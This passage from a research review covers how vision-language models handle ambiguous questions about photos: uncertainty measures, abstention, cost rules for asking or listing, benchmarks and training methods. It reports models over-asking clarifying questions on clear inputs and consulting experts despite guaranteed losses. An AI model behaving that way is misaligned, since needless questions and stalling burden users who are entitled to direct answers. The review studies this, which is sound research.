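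Wang and colleagues describe the test as the best case for scores based on varied samples, because the valid answers differ by design. In another experiment, GPT-4o rewrote questions about real photos or made other subtle changes to how the question related to the photo. Only 16 of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and change showed a larger rise in uncertainty than random variation between samples would explain. The researchers didn't have people check the rewrites, and some may have created little ambiguity. Real photos also differ from CLEVR scenes in ways that could make all the sampled answers refer to the same object, such as a bus that fills half the frame.

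The researchers also gave CLEVR questions false premises. Uncertainty rose for 61% to 79% of these questions in the three models with usable results. The share of replies that denied the premise or declined to answer also rose, by 59 percentage points for Gemma, 81 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 94 for Qwen, so again the reply itself often contained the warning.

### An unclear image is not an unclear question

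Some researchers try to get more varied samples by changing the input. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, change only the image. They make ten copies of a photo, add slight random noise to each and ask the same question about every copy. They then group the answers by meaning and choose a typical answer p_k for each group. If w_k is the group's share of the answers and d is the difference in meaning between two typical answers, the score is

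U = Σ w_k w_j d(p_k, p_j), summed over all pairs of different groups

The score is high when large groups of answers differ greatly in meaning.

This method is meant to address a weakness of ordinary semantic entropy, which can be low when a model misreads a misleading image. When Qwen2.5-VL answered wrongly and its internal representation of the image had low estimated uncertainty, its answers varied little across repeated samples. Adding noise to those images increased the variation.

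The new score also predicted errors better than semantic entropy did. On A-OKVQA, it distinguished Qwen2.5-VL's wrong answers from its right ones with an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.702 for semantic entropy. On VILP, a set of images that contradict what the wording of the question suggests, the figures were 0.650 and 0.535. For Gemma 3, though, the new score was only slightly better on VILP, at 0.665 compared with 0.660.

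Ta and colleagues also claim that methods that paraphrase the question mostly measure sensitivity to wording. To test this, they combined several paraphrases with several noisy copies of each image and grouped the answers by meaning. They then calculated how much of each group came from its most common paraphrase and how much from its most common image copy. For Qwen2.5-VL, the averages were 54.3% and 38.8%, so the answer depended more on the paraphrase than on the noise. For Gemma 3, the averages were close, at 37.4% and 34.6%.

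The comparison depends on how strong the changes are. In a separate measurement, paraphrases shifted the combined representation of image and question more than four times as far as the noise did, so stronger noise might have narrowed the gap. The claim also doesn't apply to ordinary semantic entropy, which leaves the question unchanged.

More importantly, the method detects unclear images but not unclear questions. If a photo shows three sharp, readable bottles, adding slight noise doesn't change which one is largest, so all ten answers may still be "ibuprofen", giving an uncertainty score of zero.

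To detect an unclear question, varying its meaning makes more sense than varying its wording. Rewording "What is the medicine?" as "Which medicine is this?" doesn't help, but "What is the medicine on the left?" specifies one possible meaning. Nahum and colleagues have a model write such clarifications, group those with the same meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups without answering any of them. If the question is equally likely to refer to any of three bottles, the entropy is 1.58 bits, even if the model would answer "ibuprofen" for all three. If one bottle has a 95% chance of being the one meant and the others have 2.5% each, the entropy is about 0.34 bits.

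On a set of ambiguous and clear questions about images, the approach based on meanings reached an AUROC of 0.63 with both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.2 90B. Methods that compared answers reached between 0.58 and 0.63. Asking Claude whether a question was ambiguous gave 0.52, which is close to chance. The approach based on meanings also used far fewer output tokens, about 138 per question compared with at least 573.

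An AUROC of 0.63 is still too low for dependable warnings. The method also counts only the meanings that the model generates, so a model that misses two of the three bottles may not write any clarifications. When the model does find every possible referent, the method will give a high uncertainty score even to a photo of three red buses, where the ambiguity is harmless.

### Declining to answer

A system can also use a confidence score for selective answering, which means it answers when the score is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) applied this to VQA models in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*. They measured coverage, which is the share of questions the system answers, and risk, which is the error rate on those answers.

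In one study, the most accurate model scored about 70% on the VQA v2 dataset. Using the probability of its top answer as a confidence score, the model could answer only 6.8% of the questions while keeping its error rate on them to 1%. Adding a separately trained selector, which predicts how accurate each answer will be, raised that share to 15.7%. A selector that rejected only wrong answers would have raised it to 65.7%.

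Whitehead and colleagues trained the selector to predict standard VQA accuracy, which can give full marks to both "red" and "blue" for a photo of two buses. A selector that predicts this score perfectly will assign "red" the highest possible confidence, so the system will give that answer without a warning.

More recent systems give the selector more information. In SIEVES, a model zooms in on parts of the image and shows them along with its answer. A small selector then judges whether the answer is correct, whether the model zoomed in on the right place and whether the answer fits what is visible there. On V* Bench, a set of high-resolution photos, this method let Gemini 3 Pro answer 95% of the questions with an error rate of 5% on those it answered.

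VizWiz was much harder. Even at 20% risk, SIEVES let Gemini 3 Pro answer only 8.1% of the questions and OpenAI's o3 only 11.7%. The models' overall accuracy on VizWiz was 44% and 47%, which limits what any selector can achieve. With stated confidence instead of a trained selector, coverage was zero for both models.

Visual evidence may not help if the referent is unclear. When a model zooms in on the largest of several bottles and reads "ibuprofen" from its label, the close-up fully supports the answer. The selector also receives the full photo, so it could still detect the other bottles, but it is unlikely to learn to do so if every question in its training data is paired with one known region.

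Even if a score detects the ambiguity, abstaining gives the user only "I don't know", when a model that can read all three labels could list the drugs or ask which bottle the user means. A single score also doesn't show why confidence is low. Goloburda and colleagues recommend replacing it with separate estimates for gaps in knowledge, multiple valid answers and unclear questions, so that a system can choose between abstaining, giving several answers and asking for clarification.

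## How should replies to ill-posed questions be scored?

Developers who want a model to choose between answering, listing and asking need a score that favours each reply only where it helps the user. One-answer scoring never credits a clarifying question. Crediting every clarifying question would be no better, because a model could score well by always asking. Language models can already seek help too often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) let models either answer a multiple-choice question themselves or consult an expert for a stated score penalty. Models still consulted the expert when doing so guaranteed a lower score.

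### When is a question worth its cost?

Suppose a photo shows three medicine bottles holding different drugs, and the user asks "What is the medicine?" Let p_max be the probability that the user means the likeliest bottle, L the cost of a wrong answer and c the cost of a clarifying question, including the user's time and effort. A model that answers for the likeliest bottle has an expected loss of (1 − p_max) × L. A model that asks first loses c and then gives the right answer. Asking is therefore better when

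(1 − p_max) × L > c

Suppose a question could refer to any of three bottles, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let c = 1 be the penalty for asking which bottle is meant, and let L be the penalty for a wrong answer. If L = 10, answering for the most likely bottle has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is more than c, so the model should ask. If L = 2, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is less than c, so the model should answer.

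The model should ask when p_max is below 1 − c/L. This threshold is 0.9 for L = 10 and 0.5 for L = 2, so no single confidence threshold suits both cases. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, call such thresholds brittle because developers have to tune them for each task. Their method instead weighs the expected benefit of a question against the effort it requires from the user.

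The approach is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user or opened the calendar, depending on that probability and how bad a mistake would be.

### If the question doesn't settle the matter

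The rule assumes that the user's reply resolves the ambiguity. If it does so only with probability s, and the model otherwise answers about the most likely bottle, asking is better when s × (1 − p_max) × L > c. With L = 10, a question that succeeds half the time is still worth asking (2 > 1), but one that succeeds a fifth of the time is not (0.8 < 1). A blind user may be unable to answer "Which bottle?" unless the question describes the bottles.

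The rule also assumes that the model reads every label correctly. Jang and Kim took 100 of AQuA's level 3 questions, which call for clarification, and gave their two trained models a hint that identified the object. With the hint, the models answered 80% and 73% of the questions correctly.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a study of robots that receive spoken-style instructions, gives a rule that covers such cases. The robot should ask only if the penalty for asking plus the expected loss after the reply is below the expected loss of the best immediate action. If the model misreads one label in five and L = 10, answering at once is right with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so its expected loss is 5.2. Asking has an expected loss of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, so it is still the better choice.

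If two bottles hold the same drug, their probabilities should be added. When the bottles with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 both hold ibuprofen, the expected loss from answering "ibuprofen" falls to 0.1 × 10 = 1, and asking is no longer better than answering.

The size of each penalty is a matter of judgement. Derner assigns a penalty of 5 for carrying out an ambiguous instruction, 1 for asking about a clear one and 0 for asking about an ambiguous one, and describes these values as a preference, not an estimate. A test can score each reply by its penalty and report the average, as Derner does, but the ranking of systems may depend on the chosen penalties. Derner therefore repeated the analysis with ten other sets of penalties.

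### Adding lists to the comparison

A list avoids the extra round of conversation but takes longer to read or hear. Suppose each answer after the first costs the user 0.3. For the three bottles, the expected losses are then as follows:

| Reply | L = 10 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for the likeliest bottle | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| List the two likeliest | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| List all three | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ask which one | 1.0 | 1.0 |

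With these penalties, asking is never the best reply when there are three bottles. Listing every bottle is penalized less than asking when there are up to four bottles, and more when there are five or more. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and someone who uses a screen reader might set it higher. The comparison also assumes that the user can tell which item on the list is theirs.

People switch from listing the options to asking a clarifying question as the number of options grows. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, gave 125 people scenes such as a customer asking a bartender "What drinks do you have?" The bar had four or eight drinks, half of them alcoholic, and the customer's likely preference was either clear or unclear. When the preference was unclear, people listed everything more often with four drinks and asked a clarifying question more often with eight.

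In a second experiment, 118 people rated how likely they were to take various actions after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there were two cabinets instead of one, but no further when there were three. Making a mistake more serious, for example by changing it from opening the wrong cabinet to smashing the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4.5 points. Both increases were in the direction expected under the rule, but the seriousness of a mistake mattered much less than whether there was any doubt at all. The scenes were imagined, so the consequences may have seemed less real than they would at home.

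### Behavioural accuracy

Riedler and colleagues set no costs and count appropriate replies instead. Their measure, behavioural accuracy, treats a reply as right if the model asks or lists when the question is ambiguous, or does neither when it is clear. If a is the share of ambiguous questions that get such a reply and u is the share of clear ones that do, then on a test with equal numbers of both

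behavioural accuracy = (a + (1 − u)) / 2

A model that always asks has a = 1 and u = 1, and a model that never asks or lists has a = 0 and u = 0. Both score 50%, so the measure favours neither habit, but it also doesn't show which one a model leans towards.

In Riedler and colleagues' results, one method made models ask for clarification or list possible answers on 86.4% of ambiguous questions and 66.3% of clear ones. The rates for a second method were 73.6% and 17.0%. The second method had much higher behavioural accuracy (77.0% against 59.0%), but someone asking about medicines might still prefer the first because it missed only about half as many ambiguous questions.

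Two models can have the same score but suit different uses. Suppose model A asks for clarification on 90% of ambiguous questions and 40% of clear ones, while model B does so on 60% and 10%. Both score 75%. If 50 of every 1,000 questions in everyday use are ambiguous, A asks for clarification 425 times and misses 5 ambiguous questions, while B asks 125 times and misses 20. A makes 300 more requests to catch 15 more ambiguous questions, so with c = 1, A is better only if a direct answer to an ambiguous question has an expected loss above 20. In a test of 1,000 questions, half of them ambiguous, A still makes 300 more requests but catches 150 more ambiguous questions, so the expected loss only has to exceed 2. Readers can make this calculation for their own use only if a study reports how often the model asks for clarification on ambiguous and clear questions separately.

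Behavioural accuracy also gives a useless clarifying question the same credit as a useful one. Cao and colleagues avoid this by having GPT-4o play the user and reply to the model's question, then scoring the model's final answer. But final accuracy does not penalise needless questions, so their comparison with a system that always asks is essential. GPT-4o also bases its replies on the photo, so it may be able to answer "Which bottle?" when a blind user could not.

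### When people disagree about the right reply

Jang and Kim had three workers choose a reply to each question. The majority choice matched AQuA's in 98 of the 100 cases that called for a direct answer, but in only 64 of the 100 that called for a list or a clarifying question.

The study probably overstates how much people agree on their own. The workers read definitions that told them to list when there were few plausible targets and to ask when the scene was highly ambiguous. Other workers had already approved every question as a good example of its level. On the other hand, the 36 mismatches include any cases where the three workers all chose differently, so a majority didn't necessarily prefer another reply in all 36.

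Scoring replies against a single prescribed kind is reasonable for clear questions but doubtful for ambiguous ones. One of Jang and Kim's small trained models gave the prescribed kind of reply in 82% of level 2 cases and 86% of level 3 cases, while the human majority chose it in 64% of cases at each level. The model had learned AQuA's rule for when to list possible answers and when to ask for clarification, and it followed that rule more closely than people did. Gains above 64% at these levels may not make the replies better for users.

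Testoni and colleagues accept both lists and clarifying questions, which fits their finding that volunteers used the two about equally. Another option is to collect more human choices for each question and accept any reply that several people chose, as the VQA accuracy formula does for answers. But this would also reward a risky guess if enough people made it. Scoring by expected loss handles this better. With L = 10, the expected loss is 0.6 for listing all three drugs, 1 for asking and 4 for answering directly, so a model loses little by listing or asking.

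### Who decides what kind of reply it was?

Because replies are free text, most of these studies use a language model to classify them. The table compares such judges with human annotators.

| Judge | What it decides | Input | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Explicit, implicit or high risk | Question and reply | Kappa 0.94 | Kappa 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Explicit, implicit or high risk | Question, reply and photo | Kappa 0.67 | Kappa 0.97 |
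| Llama 3.1 8B | Whether the reply asks for clarification | Question and reply | 90–91%, kappa 0.78–0.80 | 97%, kappa 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Whether the reply lists answers | Question and reply | 89–90%, kappa 0.76–0.78 | 91%, kappa 0.80 |
| GPT-5-mini | Which AQuA strategy the reply uses | Reply | 199 of 200 | Not reported |
| GPT-5-mini | Whether the reply is true to the photo | Question, reply and photo | 195 of 200 | Not reported |

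The first two rows come from Testoni and colleagues, who conclude that a judge with access to the photo is unreliable because vision-language models struggle with ambiguity themselves. That may be right, but the two judges are different models of different sizes, which could also explain the lower agreement. A cleaner comparison would have one model judge the same replies with and without the photo.

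Jang and Kim's near-perfect figures are not directly comparable with the others because their annotators assessed whether GPT-5-mini's verdicts were correct, whereas Riedler and colleagues' annotators labelled 100 replies per dataset without seeing the judge's labels. People who see a verdict first may be more inclined to accept it. The AQuA strategy judge also ignores the question, so it can't assess whether a clarifying question is relevant to what the user asked. Riedler and colleagues' judge gives no credit for a clarifying question that is unrelated or that comes after the model has settled on an object.

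Checking whether a list is true requires a judge that can see the photo, a human rater, or an exact set of valid answers. CLEVR's computer-generated scenes allow exact answer sets, but they are much simpler than a photo of a bathroom shelf. Answer sets for real photos can be incomplete because annotators easily overlook objects, as the missing outlines in VQ-FocusAmbiguity show.

### What a sound test needs

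Each ambiguous question needs a closely matching clear one. Otherwise a model can score well by reacting to words such as "this". Riedler and colleagues' text classifier used such words to sort most of AQuA's questions without the photos. Derner wrote clear, ambiguous, impossible and unsafe versions of each of 50 robot tasks, so that a model couldn't identify the category from the task alone. For questions about photos, researchers could go further by keeping the wording identical and changing only the photo.

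The correct answer should also depend on which possible referent is meant, as it does in RACQUET. Otherwise, the test will penalize harmless direct replies. Derner likewise left out kitchen instructions that were ambiguous only between interchangeable pieces of tableware, since a sensible assistant would just pick one.

People should check the labels without knowing what the researchers intended. Derner chose an action for 608 instructions before looking at the intended label. For 80 kitchen instructions from an existing benchmark, the choice matched the intended label on 34 of the 40 clear ones and 36 of the 40 ambiguous ones. This was one person checking the study's own data, but the method was stricter than AQuA's, in which workers saw the assigned level and marked it as a pass or a fail.

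Finally, when a reply lists several objects, the test should check whether the facts in the list are correct. For each of Riedler and colleagues' three models, a student annotator compared replies with the photos, including 50 replies to ambiguous questions. Depending on the model, 26 to 31 of these 50 accurately listed several objects, and another 9 to 16 listed several objects but contained a factual error. Neither this check nor Jang and Kim's covered omissions. A reply that correctly names the drugs in two of three bottles would pass, but it could mislead a user who meant the third.

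## Can models be made to ask or list when they should?

Early attempts to make VQA systems handle ambiguous questions did so without asking the user. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2023), in *Rephrase, Augment, Reason*, had a system rewrite an unclear question and answer the new version. They chose this approach partly because asking for clarification takes users' time, and partly because standard VQA tests are fixed sets of questions with no user to ask.

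Their system first has a VLM caption the image and describe the objects that seem relevant. It works these details into up to four new versions of the question and drops any that contradict the original. It then answers the original and each remaining version, and returns the answer the model gives the highest probability.

This raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points on VQAv2 and 7.9 on VizWiz. When the researchers instead used the stored answers to choose the best version, the gains reached 9.8 and 20.1 points. Some of the difference is luck, because five attempts are more likely to include the right answer than one, but the difference also suggests that choosing by the model's confidence often led to the wrong version.

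Confidence is an especially poor guide when the referent is unclear, because a system that relies on it will favor whichever reading of the question is easiest to answer. If a photo shows three medicine bottles and only the left one has a legible label, the system will probably treat "What is the medicine?" as a question about the left bottle. The user then hears "ibuprofen" without learning that the system answered only about that bottle.

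Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and colleagues (2022), in *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, suggested showing users a rewritten version of their question. Given an image and an answer, their model generates a question that the answer fits. For example, "What kind of flowers are these?" can be about species or color, so the answer "daisy" should produce a question about species. In a check of 100 examples, people who saw the original question accepted answers to either reading about equally often. When they saw the rewritten question, they accepted the matching answer more often than the other. A reply such as "What is the medicine in the left bottle? Ibuprofen" would still rest on a guess, but the user could correct it.

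### Learning to ask from examples

To train a model to ask, researchers need to know what the user meant, and most VQA datasets don't record this. For ClearVQA, Jian and colleagues got around the problem by starting with clear questions that had known answers and making them vague. The original question then shows what the imaginary user wanted to know. ClearVQA covers three types of ambiguity:

- Referential ambiguity, where a phrase fits several objects.
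- Underspecified intent, where the question doesn't say enough about what the user wants to know.
- Spelling ambiguity, where a misspelled word may change the meaning and the image is needed to work out the right one.

GPT-4 wrote the vague questions and a clarifying question for each. It worked from captions written by a VLM and didn't see the photos, so it couldn't check whether a phrase like "the man" fitted more than one person. Twelve volunteers filtered the test set, but writing questions from captions may still help explain why Riedler and colleagues' annotator judged only about half of the referential questions ambiguous.

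Jian and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on pairs of better and worse replies. For clear questions, the worse reply was a pointless request for clarification, which they generated by making the model start its reply with words such as "Are you referring to" and complete the sentence.

During testing, GPT-4 played the user and answered each clarifying question with "yes" or "no". The model could ask up to three questions. If the answers didn't establish what the user meant, the system discarded the exchange and made the model answer directly. The larger model, with 13 billion parameters, scored 37.9 out of 100 for accuracy on ambiguous questions this way, compared with 31.6 when it had to answer at once.

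The clarifying questions also describe the image, which might help the model even if the user's reply added nothing. To test this, the researchers replaced the exchange with a caption that the simulated user always confirmed. The model then scored 33.3, so about 4.6 of the 6.3 points came from the exchange itself.

Training helped most on misspelled questions. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter model gained 8.4 points on them over the untrained LLaVA, compared with 4.9 on questions with an unclear referent. A misspelled word often has one obvious correction, so the first guess is likely to get a "yes". But if a user is equally likely to mean any of three bottles, "Do you mean the one on the left?" will get a "no" two times out of three. Jian and colleagues note that after a wrong guess, their models seldom ask a genuinely new question.

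They also tested the models on 400 ambiguous questions that people had written for VQAv2. The larger model asked for clarification on 41% of them, compared with 54% in the main test, and asking raised its score by 4.4 points. Some of the benefit therefore carries over to questions that nobody made vague on purpose.

### Rewarding the right kind of reply

ClearVQA only teaches a model to ask or answer, while AQuA also teaches it to list. Jang and Kim first trained two small models to imitate example replies and then used reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes several replies to the same question, a judge scores them, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. The judge, GPT-5-mini, gave these scores:

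| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right kind of reply, true to the photo | 1 |
| Right kind of reply, with a factual error | 0.7 |
| Wrong kind of reply | 0 |

The share of replies of the right kind rose from 32.8% to 86.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. Part of the gain comes from the wording that level 1 requires. Without that level, the average still rises from 43.7% to 89.4%.

Imitation alone had already brought the overall score to 83.8%. The second stage mostly changed which questions the model got right. Its score on questions that called for a list rose from 61.3% to 82.2%, but its score at level 1, where one object is the obvious referent, fell from 92.2% to 77.0%. In one such case, most people would assume the question is about a cat's eyes, but the model also considered the eyes of a sculpture.

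The training barely made this model's replies more truthful. The judge found claims that didn't match the photo in 20.1% of replies before training and 18.9% afterwards. The reward may be partly responsible. Suppose a question calls for a list of three medicines, but the model can read only one of the labels. It scores 0.7 if it names that drug and invents the other two, but 0 if it names only the drug it can read. For questions about medicines, a developer would want an invented drug name to score lower than an incomplete answer.

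Reinforcement learning can still improve accuracy with this reward. For the other model, InternVL3-2B, imitation raised the share of replies with false claims from 23.4% to 33.9%, and the second stage then lowered it to 19.6%.

A bigger doubt about these results is that GPT-5 wrote both the training and test questions. GPT-5-mini then filtered them, assigned the training rewards and graded the test. The trained models may have learned to recognize GPT-5's way of writing ambiguous questions, especially since words like "this" make many of them easy to spot.

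Jang and Kim also tested the models on 400 questions about photos from Open Images. The trained Qwen model gave the right kind of reply in 97%, 87%, 76% and 89% of cases at the four levels. This is good evidence that the training works on new photos. But the researchers used the same procedure to write these questions, so the test doesn't show how the models would handle questions from people.

### Rewarding a question for its effect

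AQuA's reward doesn't check whether a clarifying question helps the model find the answer. Cao and colleagues tried to reward this directly. Their system has three parts, all built on the same VLM. A controller decides whether to ask, a second model writes the clarifying question, and a third answers the user. The second model learns from a reward that adds up five scores:

| What the reward checks | Points |
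|---|---|
| The output ends with a question mark and has fewer than 50 words | 0.5, otherwise −0.5 |
| It uses typical question words and keywords for the missing information, such as "which" and "country" | 0.3 for both, 0.1 for one, −0.1 for neither |
| The user's reply changes the final answer | 0.5, otherwise −0.3 |
| Its wording differs from the original question | 0.3, −0.1 or −0.3, depending on the overlap |
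| It resembles a reference question that a person approved | 0 to 1 |

As in AQuA, training compares several attempts at the same question. If three candidate questions score 2.2, 1.3 and 0.4, the average is 1.3, so training makes the first more likely and the third less likely.

The third score comes closest to measuring usefulness, but it rewards any change in the answer, including a change from right to wrong. For example, the untrained model answers that driving in the left lane is allowed. The trained model asks whether the road is one-way or two-way, is told that it is two-way, and answers that driving there isn't allowed. This change would earn the 0.5 points, even though the exchange didn't establish which country the road is in.

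The training improved the questions. When the researchers rated a sample by hand for whether each question resolved the ambiguity, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.50 before training. Most of the gain in final accuracy came from the first question, and further questions added little or sometimes made the answers worse.

### Changing a model's behavior without retraining it

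Prompting is easier than training, but its effects vary between models. AmbiSteer (Riedler et al.) combines a prompt with activation steering, which changes a model's hidden states as it generates text without changing its weights.

To find the right change, they prepared two replies to each of several hundred ambiguous questions. One asked for clarification or listed the possibilities, and the other described a single object. They then averaged the difference between the hidden states for the two replies:

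v = average of (h for asking or listing − h for a single answer)

Replies that ask or list may also be longer or use different words, and v could reflect these differences. In the main experiments, the researchers therefore presented both replies as options A and B of a multiple-choice question, so the two texts differed only in the letter chosen at the end.

When the model answers a new question, the system adds a multiple of v to its hidden states:

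h′ = h + αv

A positive α should make the model more likely to ask or list, and a negative α should make it more likely to answer directly.

On ambiguous questions from ClearVQA, steering alone made Qwen3-VL ask for clarification in only 3% of cases. When prompted to ask if the question was ambiguous, the model did so in 44% of cases, and with both steering and the prompt, in 92%. But the combination also made it ask about most of the clear questions. On a set with equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions, the model responded appropriately only 51.3% of the time with the combination, compared with 63.0% with the prompt alone.

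To prevent this, Riedler and colleagues used their probe on Qwen3-VL to set the sign of α, positive for questions it classifies as ambiguous and negative for the rest. This step raised behavioural accuracy from 59.0% to 77.0% on average across three models and both datasets. The prompt alone averaged 61.6%, about 15 points below the full method.

The remaining errors had different causes in the two datasets. In 72% to 96% of the errors on ClearVQA, depending on the model, the probe had misclassified the question. When the researchers set α from the correct labels instead, Molmo2's score rose from 75.2% to 96.2%. On AQuA, most errors occurred even though the probe was right, usually because the model didn't produce the intended behavior. Better detection would therefore help a great deal on ClearVQA but much less on AQuA.

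AmbiSteer also doesn't provide a way to choose between asking and listing. The researchers used one prompt and set of steering vectors to elicit questions on ClearVQA, and a different prompt and set of vectors to elicit lists on AQuA. An app using AmbiSteer would need a separate rule for choosing between them, whereas Jang and Kim's models learn to choose during training.

### How often do these methods ask about clear questions?

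The table shows how often several systems asked for clarification or listed possibilities when the question was ambiguous and when it was clear. In the first four rows, the figures for clear questions are estimates calculated from published precision and recall.

| System | Test | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to ask if unsure | ClearVQA | 44% | about 19% |
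| LLaVA-1.5-13B, trained by Jian and colleagues | ClearVQA | 54% | about 4% |
| 7B controller, trained by Cao and colleagues | ContextClarify | 83% | about 43% |
| The same controller | ClearVQA | 81% | about 75% |
| Prompt and steering, from Riedler and colleagues | ClearVQA and AQuA | 86% | 66% |
| The same, with the probe | ClearVQA and AQuA | 74% | 17% |

The tests differ, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. But they show that a high rate of asking on ambiguous questions can be weak evidence that a model recognizes ambiguity. The controller trained by Cao and colleagues asked for clarification on about 81% of ClearVQA's ambiguous questions but also on about three-quarters of the clear ones, so it was barely better than chance at telling the two apart. On its own dataset, training more than doubled its rate of asking for both kinds of question.

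The LLaVA model rarely asked for clarification it didn't need, and preference training made it ask more often without noticeably increasing these unnecessary requests. However, Jian and colleagues mixed in randomly chosen clear questions instead of pairing each vague question with a similarly worded clear one, so the model may have learned to recognize GPT-4's vague phrasing. The same caution applies to the AQuA-trained Qwen model, which answered 99.6% of level 0 questions directly.

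If only 50 of every 1,000 questions are ambiguous, a model with the rates in the last row would ask or list appropriately 37 times and unnecessarily about 162 times, so four out of five of these replies would be unnecessary. At the LLaVA model's rates, it would ask 27 useful questions and about 33 needless ones. An unnecessary list may be only a minor inconvenience, but someone who often has to answer pointless questions may stop using the app.

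### Does asking lead to the right answer?

Cao and colleagues report final accuracy on ClearVQA of 8.3% for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, 20.5% for a version that always asked, and 34.5% for the full system, which could ask or answer directly.

The controller's accuracy doesn't easily explain this last gain. With a perfect controller, the system reached 41.8%, so answering every clear question directly added about 21 points over always asking. The real controller answered only about a quarter of the clear questions directly. If those questions were typical, they should have added about a quarter of those 21 points, for a score of around 26%. The controller may have answered directly in the cases where a clarifying question would have done the most harm, but it wasn't trained to do so.

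All of the VizWiz questions counted as ambiguous, so a controller that decides whether to ask could not improve on always asking. Always asking gave 39.5% and the full system 37.5%, compared with 22.5% for the untrained model.

The quality of a model's clarifying question also matters. Volunteers rated the trained LLaVA models' questions clearer and more reasonable than GPT-4o's, though slightly less faithful to the image. GPT-4o often asked for "any specific context", which left the user to work out what information was needed. A trained LLaVA model might instead ask whether the user meant a particular object, which the user can answer with "yes" or "no".

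A harder test is whether a model can identify an object through a series of questions. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (Wang and Rambow, 2026) bases such a test on a game that psychologists use to study conversation. One player, the director, knows which object is the target, and the other, the matcher, has to pick it out from a set of similar objects, such as 13 dogs or 12 abstract shapes. GPT-5.4 played the director, using descriptions that people had given in earlier games, and eight VLMs played the matcher.

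The researchers varied how much the matcher knew at the start and whether it could ask questions. In one condition, it received a full description and could not ask questions. In the other three, it could ask questions after receiving a full description, a single uninformative detail or no description. When it had no description, the director answered only "yes", "no" or "unclear". The table shows the percentage of targets that five of the models identified.

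| Matcher | Full description, no questions | Full description, questions allowed | One vague detail | No description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 71.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 65.5 | 43.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47.9 | 49.0 | 37.1 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.8 | 50.5 | 44.0 | 23.9 |

The condition with one vague detail most resembles an ambiguous question about a photo, because the user has given some information but not enough to identify the object. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did at least as well in this condition as they did with a full description and no questions. The better models can therefore ask useful questions when the task is clearly to find a particular object.

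The models asked the most questions when they had no description, but all eight still did worse than when they had a full description and couldn't ask anything. Asking more questions also didn't guarantee a better result, as Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more than GPT-5.5 but found fewer of the targets.

Four well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one of 12 objects, because they allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations of answers. But it is hard to think of properties that divide a set of baskets or abstract shapes so neatly, and the director sometimes couldn't give a clear answer. People did better overall than almost all the models, but they had played with ordinary conversation, so their results don't show how well they would do with only "yes" and "no" answers.

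The models also tended to be overconfident, particularly when they started with a vague detail or nothing. An overconfident model is likely to stop asking too soon. More reasoning helped somewhat when questions were allowed. On the abstract shapes, medium reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 52.4% to 60.7% with a full description and questions allowed, but only from 50.6% to 52.4% without questions. High reasoning brought almost no further gain.

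### Would real users benefit?

Training can teach models to ask for help in new kinds of situations. *ProactiveBench* (2026) tested 22 models on tasks where the image lacked something they needed. The models seldom asked for it, even with a hint. Fine-tuning a model made it ask more often, including in scenarios absent from its training. This is encouraging for cases such as a question about a window outside the frame, where the user could take another photo.

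People might not answer the models' questions as helpfully as the simulated users did, and unlike simulated users, they can get annoyed or give up. In ClearVQA, GPT-4 compared each clarifying question with a reference that showed what the user meant. GPT-4o, which played the user for Cao and colleagues, could see the photo. A blind user can't, and could probably answer a question about a bottle's shape more easily than one about the color of its label.

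Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026), in *CLARA*, did test a system of the same name with people, though on a different task. Users gave a vague instruction about a photo, such as tidying a desk. CLARA asked where they wanted things to go, then generated a picture of the result. Six participants rated, from 1 to 5, how well the picture matched what they had in mind. CLARA averaged 2.90, compared with 1.40 for Gemini 2.0, which generated a picture without asking anything.

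The systems' different image generators don't explain the gap, because Gemini's average rose to 2.97 when the researchers gave it the instructions that CLARA had worked out with the user. Satisfaction with the interaction also rose, from 1.30 to 3.17, so the participants didn't seem to mind the questions. But the sample was very small, at six people, and an average near 3 means that the pictures matched their intentions only moderately well. Because all the original instructions were vague, the study couldn't show how people react to unnecessary questions.

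A similar study for VQA could give blind users an app that asks or lists on some days and always answers directly on others. Before hearing each reply, users would record which object they meant, for example "the bottle in my hand." A sighted person could then check whether the answer was about that object. The researchers could also count how often users couldn't answer a clarifying question, and how often they ignored one because their original question was already clear.
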